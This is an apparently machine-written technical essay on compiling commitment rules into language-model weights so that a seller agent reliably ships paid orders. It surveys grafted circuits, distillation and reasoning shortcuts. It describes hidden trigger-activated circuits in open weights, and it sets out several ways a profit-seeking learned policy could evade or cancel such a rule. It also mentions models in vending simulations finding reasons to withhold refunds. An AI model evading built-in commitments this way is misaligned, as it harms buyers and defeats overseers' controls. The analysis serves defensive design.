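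Sums at the start of a text are another weak point. Without a start marker before the sum, Granite answered only 23 of 32 correctly. Sah traced one of these failures to the signal at the first position, which was so large that normalisation shrank the marker for the number's length, and the circuit didn't recognise the sum. Adding a start marker fixed it.

Doing nothing is a sensible default for a calculator circuit, since the host model can still try the sum itself. When a circuit that holds a promise does nothing, the decision returns to the learned policy that the rule was supposed to constrain. A rule that never ships an unpaid order is of little use to a buyer if it also ignores her payment because the amount contains a comma. The 11,134 prompts measure the chance that the circuit acts when it shouldn't, but the buyer's leak rate depends on how often it fails to act when it should.

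Sah warns that somebody could add a harmful circuit to an openly published model, and that ordinary tests would not reliably find it because it would do nothing until its trigger appeared. A dishonest seller could use this method to add an exception for orders above 5,000. Sah recommends inspecting the weights themselves. The widened matrices don't match the original model's published dimensions, the added block has no connections to the rest, and a cryptographic fingerprint shows whether a file has changed.

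### Number formats that break the circuit

The compiler's guarantees depend on how the computer rounds numbers. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. In this format, Granite's circuit got about 1% of products wrong. It computed −348 × 29 as −9,082 instead of −10,092 because one carry was too small, but got the product right with 32-bit numbers. Sah proves that the 32-bit error in the column sums that decide these carries stays below 0.15, and an error must reach 0.5 to change a carry. The bound for BF16 is 1.43, so good results in that format have been observed but not proven.

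A practical solution is to run the host in a compact format and the circuit beside it in 32 bits. This adds little overhead because the circuit has so few active weights, 1.33 million in Granite. Rounding the circuit's own weights to 8 or 4 bits produced severe errors, of 37.4 and 81.0 respectively, because the smallest gate scales became zero. Another common 16-bit format, FP16, produced invalid numbers until Sah limited the size of some weights. Compiler settings that speed up arithmetic by approximating it can also stop the circuit from being exactly silent.

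Other model designs bring further problems. The last 18 layers of Google's Gemma 4 E4B reuse some attention data from earlier layers. When Sah put part of the logical circuit in those last layers, the model overwrote the circuit's signals. Accuracy was 47.92%, and the circuit fired on 30 of 60 prompts that should not have triggered it. After Sah moved those parts to earlier layers and adjusted for Gemma's additional scaling steps, all 64 answers were correct.

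Every copy of the model includes the compiled rule, but people who download open models often compress them to fit their own hardware. Uniform 4-bit compression would leave the seller's rule in the copy but stop it from working, even though the source program the buyer had read would be unchanged.

### What the host does with a correct answer

When the host and the circuit both score the next token, the circuit's scores easily outweigh the host's. In eight cases that Sah examined, the circuit raised the logits of the correct tokens by at least 66. Even if the host scored some other token 20 higher than the correct one, the correct token would still lead by 46, and sampling would pick the other token about once in 10²⁰ draws.

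Once the answer is complete, z_circuit returns to zero and the host can write anything. All eight of those cases were failures. Given "10+ -8=", Qwen's circuit correctly wrote 2, but the host then added a 0, making the output 20. For 5,853 minus −5,258, the circuit wrote 11111 and the host added more ones. This happened mostly with bare equations. In a sentence, the surrounding words made the host more likely to continue with punctuation or another word.

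The host can also garble or reject a correct answer from the circuit. An early version of Granite's circuit wrote every digit as a separate token, although Granite had learned to read numbers in chunks of up to three digits. Granite's score on 60 school maths problems fell from 41 correct to 22. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. In one case, Granite turned 1245 into "1.2.4.5". In another, it responded to the circuit's correct product of 5 and 250 with "Wait, that's wrong".

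Sah then gave two of these digit sequences to the original Granite, without the circuit, and it made the same mistakes. The unfamiliar tokens had caused them, and a circuit that wrote numbers in Granite's usual chunks raised the score to 42. Some of the doubts in Granite's output were justified, however. Rounding had made the circuit's result wrong in five multiplications, and in four of them the text Granite generated after regaining control questioned the number.

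A seller that shares control in this way could write "True" for order 17 and then add "but the address looks incomplete, so I'll wait". Whether that was good judgement or an excuse, the circuit would have executed the rule correctly and the buyer's part would not have shipped. To prevent this, the circuit would have to keep control until the shipping call was complete, and the surrounding software would have to carry out the call without another decision from the host.

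### A module that mutes its host

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) built a circuit that keeps control for much longer. They compiled a small story generator into 40 layers and placed them before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The generator writes one character at a time using 8,192 new tokens, one for each combination of 64 characters and 128 repeating positions.

On ordinary text, the 40 layers contribute exactly zero and the host behaves almost as before. On a character token, the 40 layers compute the next character and set a flag that makes the host's layers add nothing. The circuit's result goes straight to the output, so the host can't append a digit or text expressing doubt. Chawla and Dhiman compared 300 characters of output with a separate integer version of the generator, both at the start of a text and after a conversation, and every character matched.

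Muting doesn't completely separate the two parts. The host's running memory doesn't change, but its attention layers still store data about the muted positions, which can affect what it writes later. This may not matter for a promise if the muted stretch includes the whole action.

The generator is itself a trained network, with 5.7 million nonzero weights. Chawla and Dhiman had to train it under tight restrictions, because BF16 cannot represent every whole number above 256. Each hidden unit adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Two MLP units can compute this exactly, by the same kind of subtraction that produced `deliver` in the pledge rule. The compiled layers therefore reproduce the generator exactly, but nobody can work out what story it will generate by reading them. If a shop compiled a trained promise-keeping network this way, the copy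 would be exact, but the buyer still couldn't understand it.

The learned host also helps decide when the module runs. For each message, an external program prompts the host with the question of whether the user wants a story and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the program has the host open a tool call and write the first sentence, and the module continues from there. In a test, the host sent all 30 story requests to the module. It also wrongly sent 4 of 30 other requests, which were for a haiku, a limerick, the history of the Eiffel Tower, and an answer about a story the user had already read. A larger version, built on Qwen3.5-4B, made no mistakes on the same 60 messages.

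A score of 30 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. A host that missed 8.7% of story requests, the leak rate the factory owner could accept, would still get a perfect score in about one in 15 such tests. Story requests are also easy to recognise, and the host incurs no penalty for saying yes.

The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, compared with about 1.6 GB for a model with 0.8 billion weights in the same format. Most of the additional space comes from widening the residual stream from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions. The small size of Sah's logical circuit suggests that a rule with three conditions would need far less space.

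### Whole computers in the weights

Other projects have compiled a general computer instead of one function. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes work at the company Percepta on executing programs inside transformers. The work shows that weights can run long programs, but Sah classifies the system as a dedicated virtual machine, not a general language model, so it has no conversational model for a program to govern.

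Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* describes Qwenputer, in which the engineer Divyansh Agrawal put a simple processor into 11 layers in front of the pretrained model Qwen 3.5 4B. A compiler computed all the weights in these layers, and the processor uses the DeltaNet memory as its RAM. It has run 18 million instructions without an error and can run C programs, including the game Doom, though Doom runs very slowly.

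This would help the spare-part seller because the buyer could read the rule in a common programming language and check the result by running the same program on an ordinary computer. The number of host tokens needed depends on the length of the program. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that Agrawal's later QwenPU, which adds a unit for calculations on whole lists of numbers, takes about 25,000 host tokens per character of a story when it runs a tiny language model. Their own module needs one token per character. The seller's rule has only a few steps, so even a slow processor might be fast enough. However, Qwen sends the instructions to Qwenputer's processor and reads back the results, so starting the program and acting on its results still depend on the learned model.

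### Hosts with nothing to gain

None of these experiments gave the host an incentive to break a rule. Granite and Qwen had nothing to gain or lose from whether a sum came out as 2 or 20, and a request for a story gives a model no reason to refuse. Sah found that the modified models still declined all 40 harmful requests, as they had before the graft. This shows that the graft left the hosts' earlier safety training intact, but not how a host would treat a circuit whose answer cost it money.

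In the vending simulations, models with a profit target found reasons not to pay refunds. A host like that might get around a compiled rule without interfering with the circuit's calculation. It might write amounts with commas in its notes, answer "no" when the software prompts it to say whether a payment has arrived, or find an objection once the circuit has written "True". The closest published result to resistance is Granite's doubt about 5 times 250, which disappeared when Sah changed the tokens, but such a change wouldn't remove a profit motive.

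## Training the learned part together with the program

The hosts in the grafting experiments had never been trained with a circuit, which is partly why Granite garbled correct digits. Training the host and module together could teach the host to give the module the right inputs and act on the result, but it could also teach the host to work without the module. During training, software measures the model's errors with a single number, the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts the weights to lower it. If the loss measures only profit and pleasant replies, nothing in this process protects a commitment rule.

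Designers have tried three ways of combining training with a program, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the program and train networks around it | The module's weights | The module's inputs, and how much the output depends on it |
| Distil the program into the model | Nothing inside the model | Every weight in the model |
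| Constrain the whole network so that it converts to code | The kinds of operation the network can use | Which program it turns into |

### Programs with gaps for networks to fill

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, present a programming language called Cajal. A Cajal program can have gaps, and trained networks fill them. The seller's rule might look like this:

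```
if paid then (if cancelled then hold else ship)
        else (if cancelled then hold else hold)
```

The designer writes these two lines and leaves `paid` and `cancelled` to networks that read emails. Both branches have to check `cancelled`, even though the second line looks redundant, because Cajal doesn't let a program ignore a variable or use it twice. This restriction lets the compiler turn programs into linear functions, which a network can compute by matrix multiplication.

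The compiler represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). An ordinary conditional would then pick one branch and drop the other. A slight change in the `paid` network's output would almost never change the result, so training would get no information about how to improve that network. Cajal instead mixes the branches. If the condition is (a, b), the result is a times the first branch plus b times the second. Let p be the weight that the networks give to "paid" and c the weight they give to "cancelled", each between 0 and 1. The program then gives shipping the weight

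p(1 − c),

which is 0.72 for p = 0.9 and c = 0.2. If the right answer was to ship, training can raise p and lower c.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiled neurons agree with the source program, but only for inputs that the compiler could have produced. For a true-or-false variable, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A trained network might send (1.3, 4.7) instead, which is neither true nor false. The neurons will still compute a mixture, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture is meaningful. Even a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.72, has to be rounded in a later step before the agent can decide whether to ship a parcel, and the theorem doesn't cover that step. The researchers argue that a practical theory would have to predict how the surrounding networks learn, which nobody can do exactly, so they use experiments instead.

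### An intact path that the network stopped using

The main experiment used small pictures of handwritten digits. If the picture showed a one, the network had to return it unchanged. Otherwise it had to return a picture of a one. The program supplied the conditional and an identity path with fixed weights, which copies the input to the output. One trained network detected whether the picture showed a one, and a second turned other digits into ones.

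For about the first 100 weight updates, the network passed all sorts of digits through the identity path. By about update 150, it had stopped using the path and produced a generic picture of a 1 for every input. Over the rest of the 3,000 updates shown, it slowly went back to using the path for pictures of 1s, and by the end it copied them almost perfectly. An ordinary network without the program kept producing the generic 1.

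Comparing the identity path with the compiler's output at update 150 would have shown a perfect match, even though the path had no effect on anything. The network probably stopped using the path because only about one digit in ten is a one, so always converting does well on average. A seller that mostly answers questions could similarly neglect a rule that applies to a few orders. During training, the owner should therefore track how much the module changes the output, as well as the average loss.

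The program also helped the researchers find a mistake. The trained network failed to copy a badly written 1, which a person might have taken for a 2. Because the researchers knew what each part was for, they could check the output of the network that classified the digit, which was "not a 1". Correcting that value by hand produced the right picture. They then added a penalty to the loss for misclassifying the digit, and retraining fixed this example. The compiled path needed no repair. In the seller, this kind of fault would be in the grounding step, and the owner could penalise it in the same way if she had emails with known answers.

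In a second experiment, the program checked whether two digits were both even or both odd, while two networks learned to read the digits. This hybrid again learned faster than an ordinary network. A variant that replaced the program's exact conditional with a trainable matrix that started out random learned faster than the ordinary network but slower than the hybrid, so some of the benefit came from compiling the rule correctly. However, the training examples only marked whether the two digits were both even or both odd, so both networks could have used "true" for odd and scored just as well.

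*Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops. In its example, the network has to blur a picture the number of times given by the digit in it. The program handles the repetition, and the network learns to read the digit and apply the blur. The hybrid learned faster and from less data than a network without the compiled loop. However, if the learned blur is slightly wrong, a correct loop will repeat the error up to nine times.

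A transformer version also followed in 2026. *Compiling to transformers* points out that earlier compilers, such as Tracr, need a program that specifies everything the network does. The new compiler accepts programs with gaps, places the compiled result in an attention head, and leaves the rest of the transformer to training. In the experiments, transformers learned to use a program that reverses its input under a certain condition. With a seller's rule, the transformer would also have to keep using the rule when ignoring it was more profitable.

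### How a learned correction can cancel the program

*The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) freezes programs for use in scientific models. A scientist may know part of an equation and want a network to learn the rest. The compiler turns the known part into a module whose output matches the source program's, up to rounding error. This holds on the module's safe domain, the inputs that never lead to an undefined step such as dividing by zero. If a network supplies the module's inputs, all the remaining error comes from that network.

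The module can also be one term in a sum, with a trained network adding a correction. Sheneman tried this on a swinging pendulum, whose angle θ obeys

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ − bθ′,

where the first term is gravity and the second is damping. When the compiler had the whole equation and training had to find only the two constants, it recovered g/L, whose true value was 9.81, to within 0.08%. When the compiler had only the gravity term and a network had to learn the damping, g/L came out as 5.16. The network had absorbed part of gravity. To reproduce the true motion, it would have had to add about −4.65 sin θ to the damping it was meant to learn.

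The sum still predicted the motion quite well, with an average squared error about 18 times lower than that of a network with no compiled part, so testing only the predictions would have made the hybrid look like a success. Sheneman describes the problem as a general limitation of adding learned terms to compiled ones when both can express the same thing. In another experiment, a network learned an unknown heat source alongside a compiled law of diffusion, and the constant came out at 0.00958 instead of 0.01, so the damage seems to depend on how much the two parts overlap.

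Freezing the constant as well would have kept the gravity term correct, but not the sum. If the module computes P(x) and training rewards some other result t(x), a flexible enough correction can learn

f(x) = t(x) − P(x),

and the program then has no influence on the total. Suppose the seller's module adds 10 to the logit of the shipping call whenever it owes a part. A correction trained for profit could add nothing on small orders and −12 on orders above 5,000, while the module itself stayed intact.

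The designer can prevent this by limiting the correction. If the correction can change the difference between "ship" and "hold" by at most 3, the module's lead is still at least 7. With a lead of 7 and the two tokens otherwise level, "hold" would come up about once in 1,100 draws. This works only if the limit applies to everything the learned part adds to those two logits, including the host's own scores.

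Another option is to switch between the two parts instead of adding them. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this earlier design, which Vergara-Browne and Soto criticised for its hand-written routing. The language model gives each token a value between 0 and 1, while a compiled network gives one token a 1 and the others 0. The system picks the token with the highest value, so when a gate switches the compiled network on, the system chooses that network's token whatever values the language model gives. For 364,425 − 216,582, the language model may write 148,843, and the compiled subtraction network replaces this with the correct 147,843.

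In this design, no correction can cancel the compiled answer, but whether the agent keeps its promise depends on the gate. Weng and colleagues' gate follows predefined rules. If a designer trained the gate for profit instead, it could learn to stay shut on expensive orders.

Weng and colleagues also add to Shaw and colleagues' case for compiling a rule instead of teaching it by example. They fine-tuned a model called T5 on symbolic tasks with 10 to 20 digits, and it did worse on both shorter and longer inputs. A seller trained on medium-sized orders might likewise mishandle small orders as well as large ones, and few people would think to test the small ones.

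### Teaching the program to the host

Vergara-Browne and Soto don't keep a separate module at all. They compile a program with Tracr and then distil it, which means that they train a language model to imitate the compiled network's internal states. The loss in Tracr-Injection is the sum of three parts with equal weights:

L = L_task + L_program + L_text.

The training loss has three parts. The first penalises wrong answers on the task. The second uses a trained linear map to translate the host's residual stream into the compiled network's smaller one, then compares the two vectors at each layer. The loss at each layer is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they point the same way. The third penalises changes from the model's original predictions on ordinary text, to preserve its ability to write.

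A model could satisfy all three by storing the program's variables where the linear map reads them and calculating the answer somewhere else. To prevent this, the training procedure splits the residual stream after the last matched layer. It keeps the part in the program's subspace (the directions that the map reads) and replaces the rest with the corresponding part from another training example. Later layers then get information about the current example only through the program's subspace.

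Vergara-Browne and Soto tried this on GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, with three programs. One adds two numbers, one counts the letter x, and one checks a bracket puzzle called Shuffle-Dyck, in which each type of bracket must balance but different types may cross, as in "[(])". On new examples of the kind used in training, the distilled models scored 95.0%, 99.2% and 99.9%. Plain fine-tuning, without the program loss or the swap, scored higher on all three, at 99.7%, 99.8% and 100%. Neither method noticeably harmed the model's predictions on other text.

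The differences were larger on unfamiliar inputs, some of which the original compiled program handles perfectly.

| Test | Compiled program handles it | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: three times the length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a new type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: carrying through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
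| Addition: four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting: only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

After distillation, the model scored high on brackets, but it also did well on bracket types and lengths that the program wasn't compiled for, so the high score isn't good evidence that it was running the program. The 0.9% on four-digit sums isn't evidence that training lost the rule, since the compiled program also stops at three digits.

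The losses that matter most are in the rows where the program would have been right. The program counts x's and ignores everything else, so replacing y with z can't change its answer, but the distilled model fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. The distilled model also got fewer than half of the sums like 299 + 1 right, all of which the program handles easily. A seller distilled this way might ship reliably when customers write "Hello" and fail to ship when they write "Good morning", even though its rule doesn't mention the greeting.

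Reading the variables inside the model doesn't remove this uncertainty. On the bracket task, noise in the program's subspace reduced accuracy much more than noise in random directions, so the model seems to use those variables. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude from the results on unfamiliar inputs that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables far from its training data. A label such as `deliver` could therefore be accurate in every example the buyer sees and still be wrong in an unusual case. Their training runs used a single random seed, so a run with another seed might stop following the rule on different inputs.

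### Training a network that converts to code

The third procedure learns the program during training, so nobody writes it in advance. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a transformer so that whatever it learns can be translated into Python. As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. An attention head can read only a few named variables and copies a value from a single matching position. Each MLP is a lookup table.

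Training can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so at first each component uses a weighted mixture of its options. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training gradually concentrates the weight on one option. At the end, the conversion software keeps the most likely option for each choice and writes out the code.

On five of seven small tasks, the programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. One program also outperformed an ordinary transformer at finding names of people and places in news sentences, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a standard accuracy measure. But ordinary transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap was more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training method, because they could write a perfect program of the permitted kind by hand for many of these tasks.

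The code is also unlike what a person would write. A sorting program of about 300 lines contained a head that attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. If a seller's shipping policy came out as code like this, a buyer could in principle find an exception for large orders, which she couldn't do in an ordinary network. But she would have to search many such fragments to find it.

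Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks and found that converting a network to a program can lose most of what it has learned. Partway through training on addition, one network gave completely correct answers 90.50% of the time while it still used mixtures. The Python program extracted from it then was completely correct only 14.16% of the time. Further training sharpened the choices but raised the final score only to 56.12%. On another task, five networks all scored above 99.89%, but only one still had a perfect score at the end. A seller must therefore test the extracted program itself.

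They also show the uses and limits of reading the code. One program, which counted how often each number occurs in a list, had a perfect test score. But when given seven 4s, it counted them correctly and then answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the program had no label for it. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

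A program that ranks numbers by frequency was much harder to repair. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. It had counted the 4s correctly, but a table of learned weights converted that count into scores, taking 8.58 points off the correct answer for second place and only 1.45 off the wrong one. The program has more than 2,000 lines, and the researchers could explain this error but not the whole program. Retraining with more examples of tied counts produced a program that still got the list wrong, answering 4, 1, 1.

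Researchers can also try to extract a program from a network that trained without restrictions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers simple programs from transformers that each learned one artificial task. Researchers don't yet know whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain such programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) works on one attention head at a time. A language model writes Python functions that predict where the head attends, and the method keeps those whose predictions overlap most with the real pattern. These functions only approximate the head, so a buyer who relied on one would also need to know how often the two differ.

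### When to freeze, penalise or recompile

For a rule as short as the seller's, freezing is the best starting point. The designer can write "if paid and not cancelled, ship" directly instead of having the agent learn it from data, and training can't change the rule once it's frozen. But freezing doesn't stop the trained part from overriding the module's result, so the designer also has to send that result to the shipping call by a route that prevents this.

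Penalties are more suitable for the parts that have to be learned, such as the network that reads cancellation emails. They are a weak way to enforce the promise itself, because training balances them against everything else in the loss. Sheneman compared compiled equations with networks that were only penalised for violating the equation. On the heat problem, the penalised network's estimate of the constant was off by 92.7%, while the compiled version recovered it almost exactly. He used a standard set-up without tuning, so a tuned penalty might have done much better.

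The penalty must also be large enough for the order. Once the buyer has paid, the seller saves 4 by not shipping. If training detects 90% of broken promises and subtracts w for each one it detects, the expected penalty is 0.9w, so withholding the goods becomes unprofitable only when w is above about 4.44. For an order a thousand times larger, the seller saves 4,000, and a penalty of 5 has little effect. The designer can scale the penalty with the order, but its effect still depends on how many violations training detects.

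The owner should recompile whenever the rule changes or further training has altered the module's weights. Even a frozen module may need recompiling, because Sah's compiler sets up a circuit using the typical signal size at each layer of the host, and training the host can change those sizes. Recompiling takes seconds and gives the buyer a file she can compare with the source. A distilled rule has no separate part to replace, so the owner would have to repeat the training and test the whole seller again, including on greetings that were not in its training data.

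## How the learned part can escape the rule

A commitment rule binds the whole agent if three conditions hold:

- Every path from the learned policy to an action passes through the program module, and the module's result decides what the agent does.
- The symbols that reach the module are true.
- Neither the policy nor anyone else can change the module while the promise is in force.

Doing nothing counts as an action here, so if the seller has promised to ship, the module has to run even when the policy proposes nothing. The hourly loop runs it in that case.

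Anderson's reference monitor already had to satisfy the conditions about paths and changes. Making sure the symbols are true is a bigger problem for a hybrid agent than for an operating system, which keeps its own exact record of who may open which file. A seller may have to tell from a badly written email whether the buyer has cancelled, and it usually relies on a trained network to do so.

The learned part can escape the rule in five ways, each of which breaks one of the conditions.

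| Escape route | Example in the shop | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs | The network reads a payment of 6 as 2 | True symbols |
| Missed invocation | Nothing triggers the module for order 17 | Every path |
| Competition at the output | The module favours "ship", but the host's scores favour "hold" | Every path |
| Other action channels | The parcel leaves, and the policy asks the carrier to return it | Every path |
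| Changes to the rule | An update removes the module or retrains the network that feeds it | No changes |

### Right decisions from wrong symbols

Suppose the shop trains a network to read customers' emails and passes its output to the rule "if paid and not cancelled, ship". Old records show which orders the shop should have shipped, but nobody has marked each email as a payment or a cancellation. Training can check only the final decision, so a network can get every decision right while outputting the wrong symbols.

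Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut and study it in neurosymbolic systems, in which a network turns raw input into concepts and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance reuses that network with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the mistake, because the confused network and the correct one lead the car to the same decision on every picture.

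In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that a system can score much higher on its decisions than on the concepts behind them. They trained systems on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. On real driving scenes, another system scored 71.4 on the car's actions and 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them.

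The same paper shows how to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. The network gets every training example right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always passes this test, and any other α that passes is a shortcut. More data helps only if it contains new combinations of concepts, and some rules allow shortcuts even when the data contains every combination.

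### A rule that checks whether two digits are equal

Suppose customers send photographs of handwritten payment slips, and the shop numbers its orders from 0 to 9. The first rule checks whether the digit on the slip equals the digit on the order form. The training examples cover every pair of digits, and each is labeled only "same" or "different".

If the network reads each picture separately, a reading assigns one reported digit to each of the ten true digits. Two pictures of the same digit then always get the same report. Two different digits must get different reports, because otherwise the rule would answer "same" for a pair labelled "different". Any relabelling that keeps the ten digits apart therefore fits all the labels. There are ten possible reports for 0, nine remaining for 1, and so on, which gives

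10! = 3,628,800

readings, and only one of them is correct.

Marconato and colleagues' overview gives a smaller example of the same kind, a rule that checks whether two bits differ. When the network reads each bit separately in the same way, 2! = 2 readings fit the rule, the correct one and one that flips every bit. When it reads both bits together, 16 readings fit. For ten digits read in pairs, the number is 10¹⁰ × 90⁹⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁶, because the network can map each of the ten equal pairs to any equal pair and each of the 90 unequal pairs to any unequal pair.

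Suppose the owner reuses the digit reader in a rule that ships the part if the amount on the slip is at least 6. A relabelling gets this right only if it maps each of 6, 7, 8 and 9 to one of those four digits. That leaves 4! × 6! = 17,280 readings, or one in 210 of the possible relabellings. If prices vary and the rule has to compare any amount with any price, only the correct reading always works. A network that swaps 2 and 6 still matches slips to orders perfectly, but when the buyer pays 6, the module receives a 2 and, applying its rule correctly, treats the payment as too low.

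### Which wrong readings training produces

The count measures how many readings the labels allow, but not how likely training is to produce a wrong one. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on handwritten arithmetic and found 94 shortcuts, all in cases where the digits multiply to zero. One zero is enough to make a product zero, so the label carries no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, every shortcut moved with it. The rule also allowed wrong readings at twelve other answers, but the networks learned none of them.

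The seller's rule has a similar weakness. If a customer has cancelled, the right decision is "hold" whether or not the money arrived, so the network learns nothing about payments from cancelled orders. A shop with many cancellations therefore has less useful training data than it seems to.

In other tasks, the outcome seems closer to chance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a logic task on which every model reached 50% accuracy on the concepts, which suggests that training was as likely to produce the shortcut as the correct reading. The odds that the shop has a correct reader are probably better than one in 3.6 million, but good decisions alone don't give the owner much reason for confidence.

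A seller violates "if paid, ship" only when an order is paid and the part doesn't ship, so a network trained to avoid violations can succeed by never reporting a payment. This is the simplest shortcut and the worst one for the buyer. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, produced this failure with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes and instead gave the network the rule that if a picture turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. With semantic loss, a common method that penalises violations, the network satisfied the rule in 100% of cases by never classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9, but it recognised none of the sixes.

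Takemura and Inoue's own method represents each possible fact by a separate number, which it pushes towards 0 or 1. It recognised 92.3% of the sixes, but only 42.4% on a second collection of digits. The shop owner can check for this failure by comparing how often the network reports a payment with how often money arrives at the bank. If 100 payments arrived last week and the network reported three, a record of zero violations is very weak evidence that the rule was kept.

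### Repairing the inputs

The safest fix is to have ordinary code, rather than a network, read `paid` from the bank record. Cancellations are harder to handle this way because customers write them in their own words.

For the parts that need a network, the owner can often prevent shortcuts by design. In the seller's rule, one combination of symbols leads to "ship" (paid, not cancelled) and three lead to "hold". If a single network reports both symbols together, it can replace any of the three "hold" combinations with any other, so 3³ = 27 readings fit the labels and 26 of them are wrong. If separate networks determine whether the buyer has paid and whether she has cancelled, only the correct reading fits, as long as the training data includes unpaid orders and orders cancelled after payment. In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments on a three-bit task with complete data, every near-perfect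 system that could mix the bits had learned a shortcut, while none that handled each bit separately had done so.

A few labels help with the equality rule, although separate reading doesn't. Labels for nine of the ten digits are enough, because only one name is left for the tenth. With eight, the network could still swap the last two. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) found that even one labelled example per concept can make a large difference. Their networks classify a new input by its distance from the labelled examples, so both similarity and the rule constrain training. This method raised the concept score of a standard system from 4% to 96% on a version of the even-and-odd task, and from 25% to 94% on a logic task.

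Another option is to train the same reader for two rules at once. In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments, one system had a concept score of 0.0 after learning to add digits, 76.1 after learning to multiply them, and 99.8 after learning to do both together. The shop could similarly train its digit reader on equality and amounts together, since the equality rule alone leaves the digits undetermined.

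The owner can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that lists the alternative readings a set of rules allows. It found between 1 and 35 shortcuts in each of four digit tasks, and fixing one or two concepts removed them all. For four visual logic and driving tasks, it reached its limit of 10,000. One driving task needed 21 fixed concepts, and another still had shortcuts after both repair methods the researchers tried. The program took about half a second at most, so the check is quick even when the repair is difficult. However, it assumes that the network treats all pictures of a concept alike, so it can't rule out ordinary mistakes, such as misreading one customer's handwriting.

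### When nothing triggers the module

In some designs, the module runs only after the learned policy produces a certain output. Sah's logical circuit needs a complete formula in the text, and Chawla and Dhiman's story module needs the host to score "yes" above "no". If the seller's policy never writes the formula for order 17, the rule isn't applied to that order and the policy decides alone, even if all the symbols are true and the module is perfect.

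Suppose the triggering words appear for 95% of paid orders, and the module ships all of those. If the policy ships 60% of the remaining orders without the module, the leak rate is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. The factory owner, whose limit is 8.7%, could accept that. But this rate is an average, and the rate on large orders could be much higher.

The owner can detect missed invocations by comparing the payments in the bank record with the module's log. A payment without a matching log entry counts as a miss even if the part shipped, because the policy might act differently next time. The module's error rate doesn't include these misses, since it covers only the orders that reached the module.

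As a remedy, ordinary code can call the module for every new bank entry, or write the PLEDGE token itself. The policy may still affect whether the entry has the right form. For example, if the policy leaves the order number out of an invoice, the buyer's payment arrives without one, and the code can't match it to an order. Returning unclear payments by default limits the damage.

### When the host's scores compete with the module's

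Suppose the module has run and adds 12 to the logit of "ship", while the host's own scores favour "hold" by 8. "Ship" now leads by 4. If these are the only two tokens in play, the seller still writes "hold" with probability

1 / (1 + e¹²⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 1.8%.

This figure assumes a sampling temperature of 1. The software divides all the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so at temperature 2 the lead shrinks from 4 to 2 and the leak rate rises to 11.9%. At temperature 0.5, the lead doubles to 8 and the rate falls to 0.03%. The owner can therefore make the seller much less reliable by raising the temperature, without changing the rule or the weights.

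The result also depends on how strongly the host favours "hold". If a large order raises that preference from 8 to 12, the two tokens are equally likely and the seller fails half the time. If it rises to 14, the seller fails 88% of the time. The module adds the same 12 in each case, so a buyer who inspected it would find nothing wrong.

Other wordings make failure more likely, because the module raises the score of only one token. If ten tokens, such as "wait" and "sorry", each had the same score as "hold", one of them would come up in 10 / (10 + e⁴), or about 15%, of draws. A shipping call may also take 20 tokens to write. If the host gave a single alternative the same relative score at every token, the seller would complete the call only about 70% of the time.

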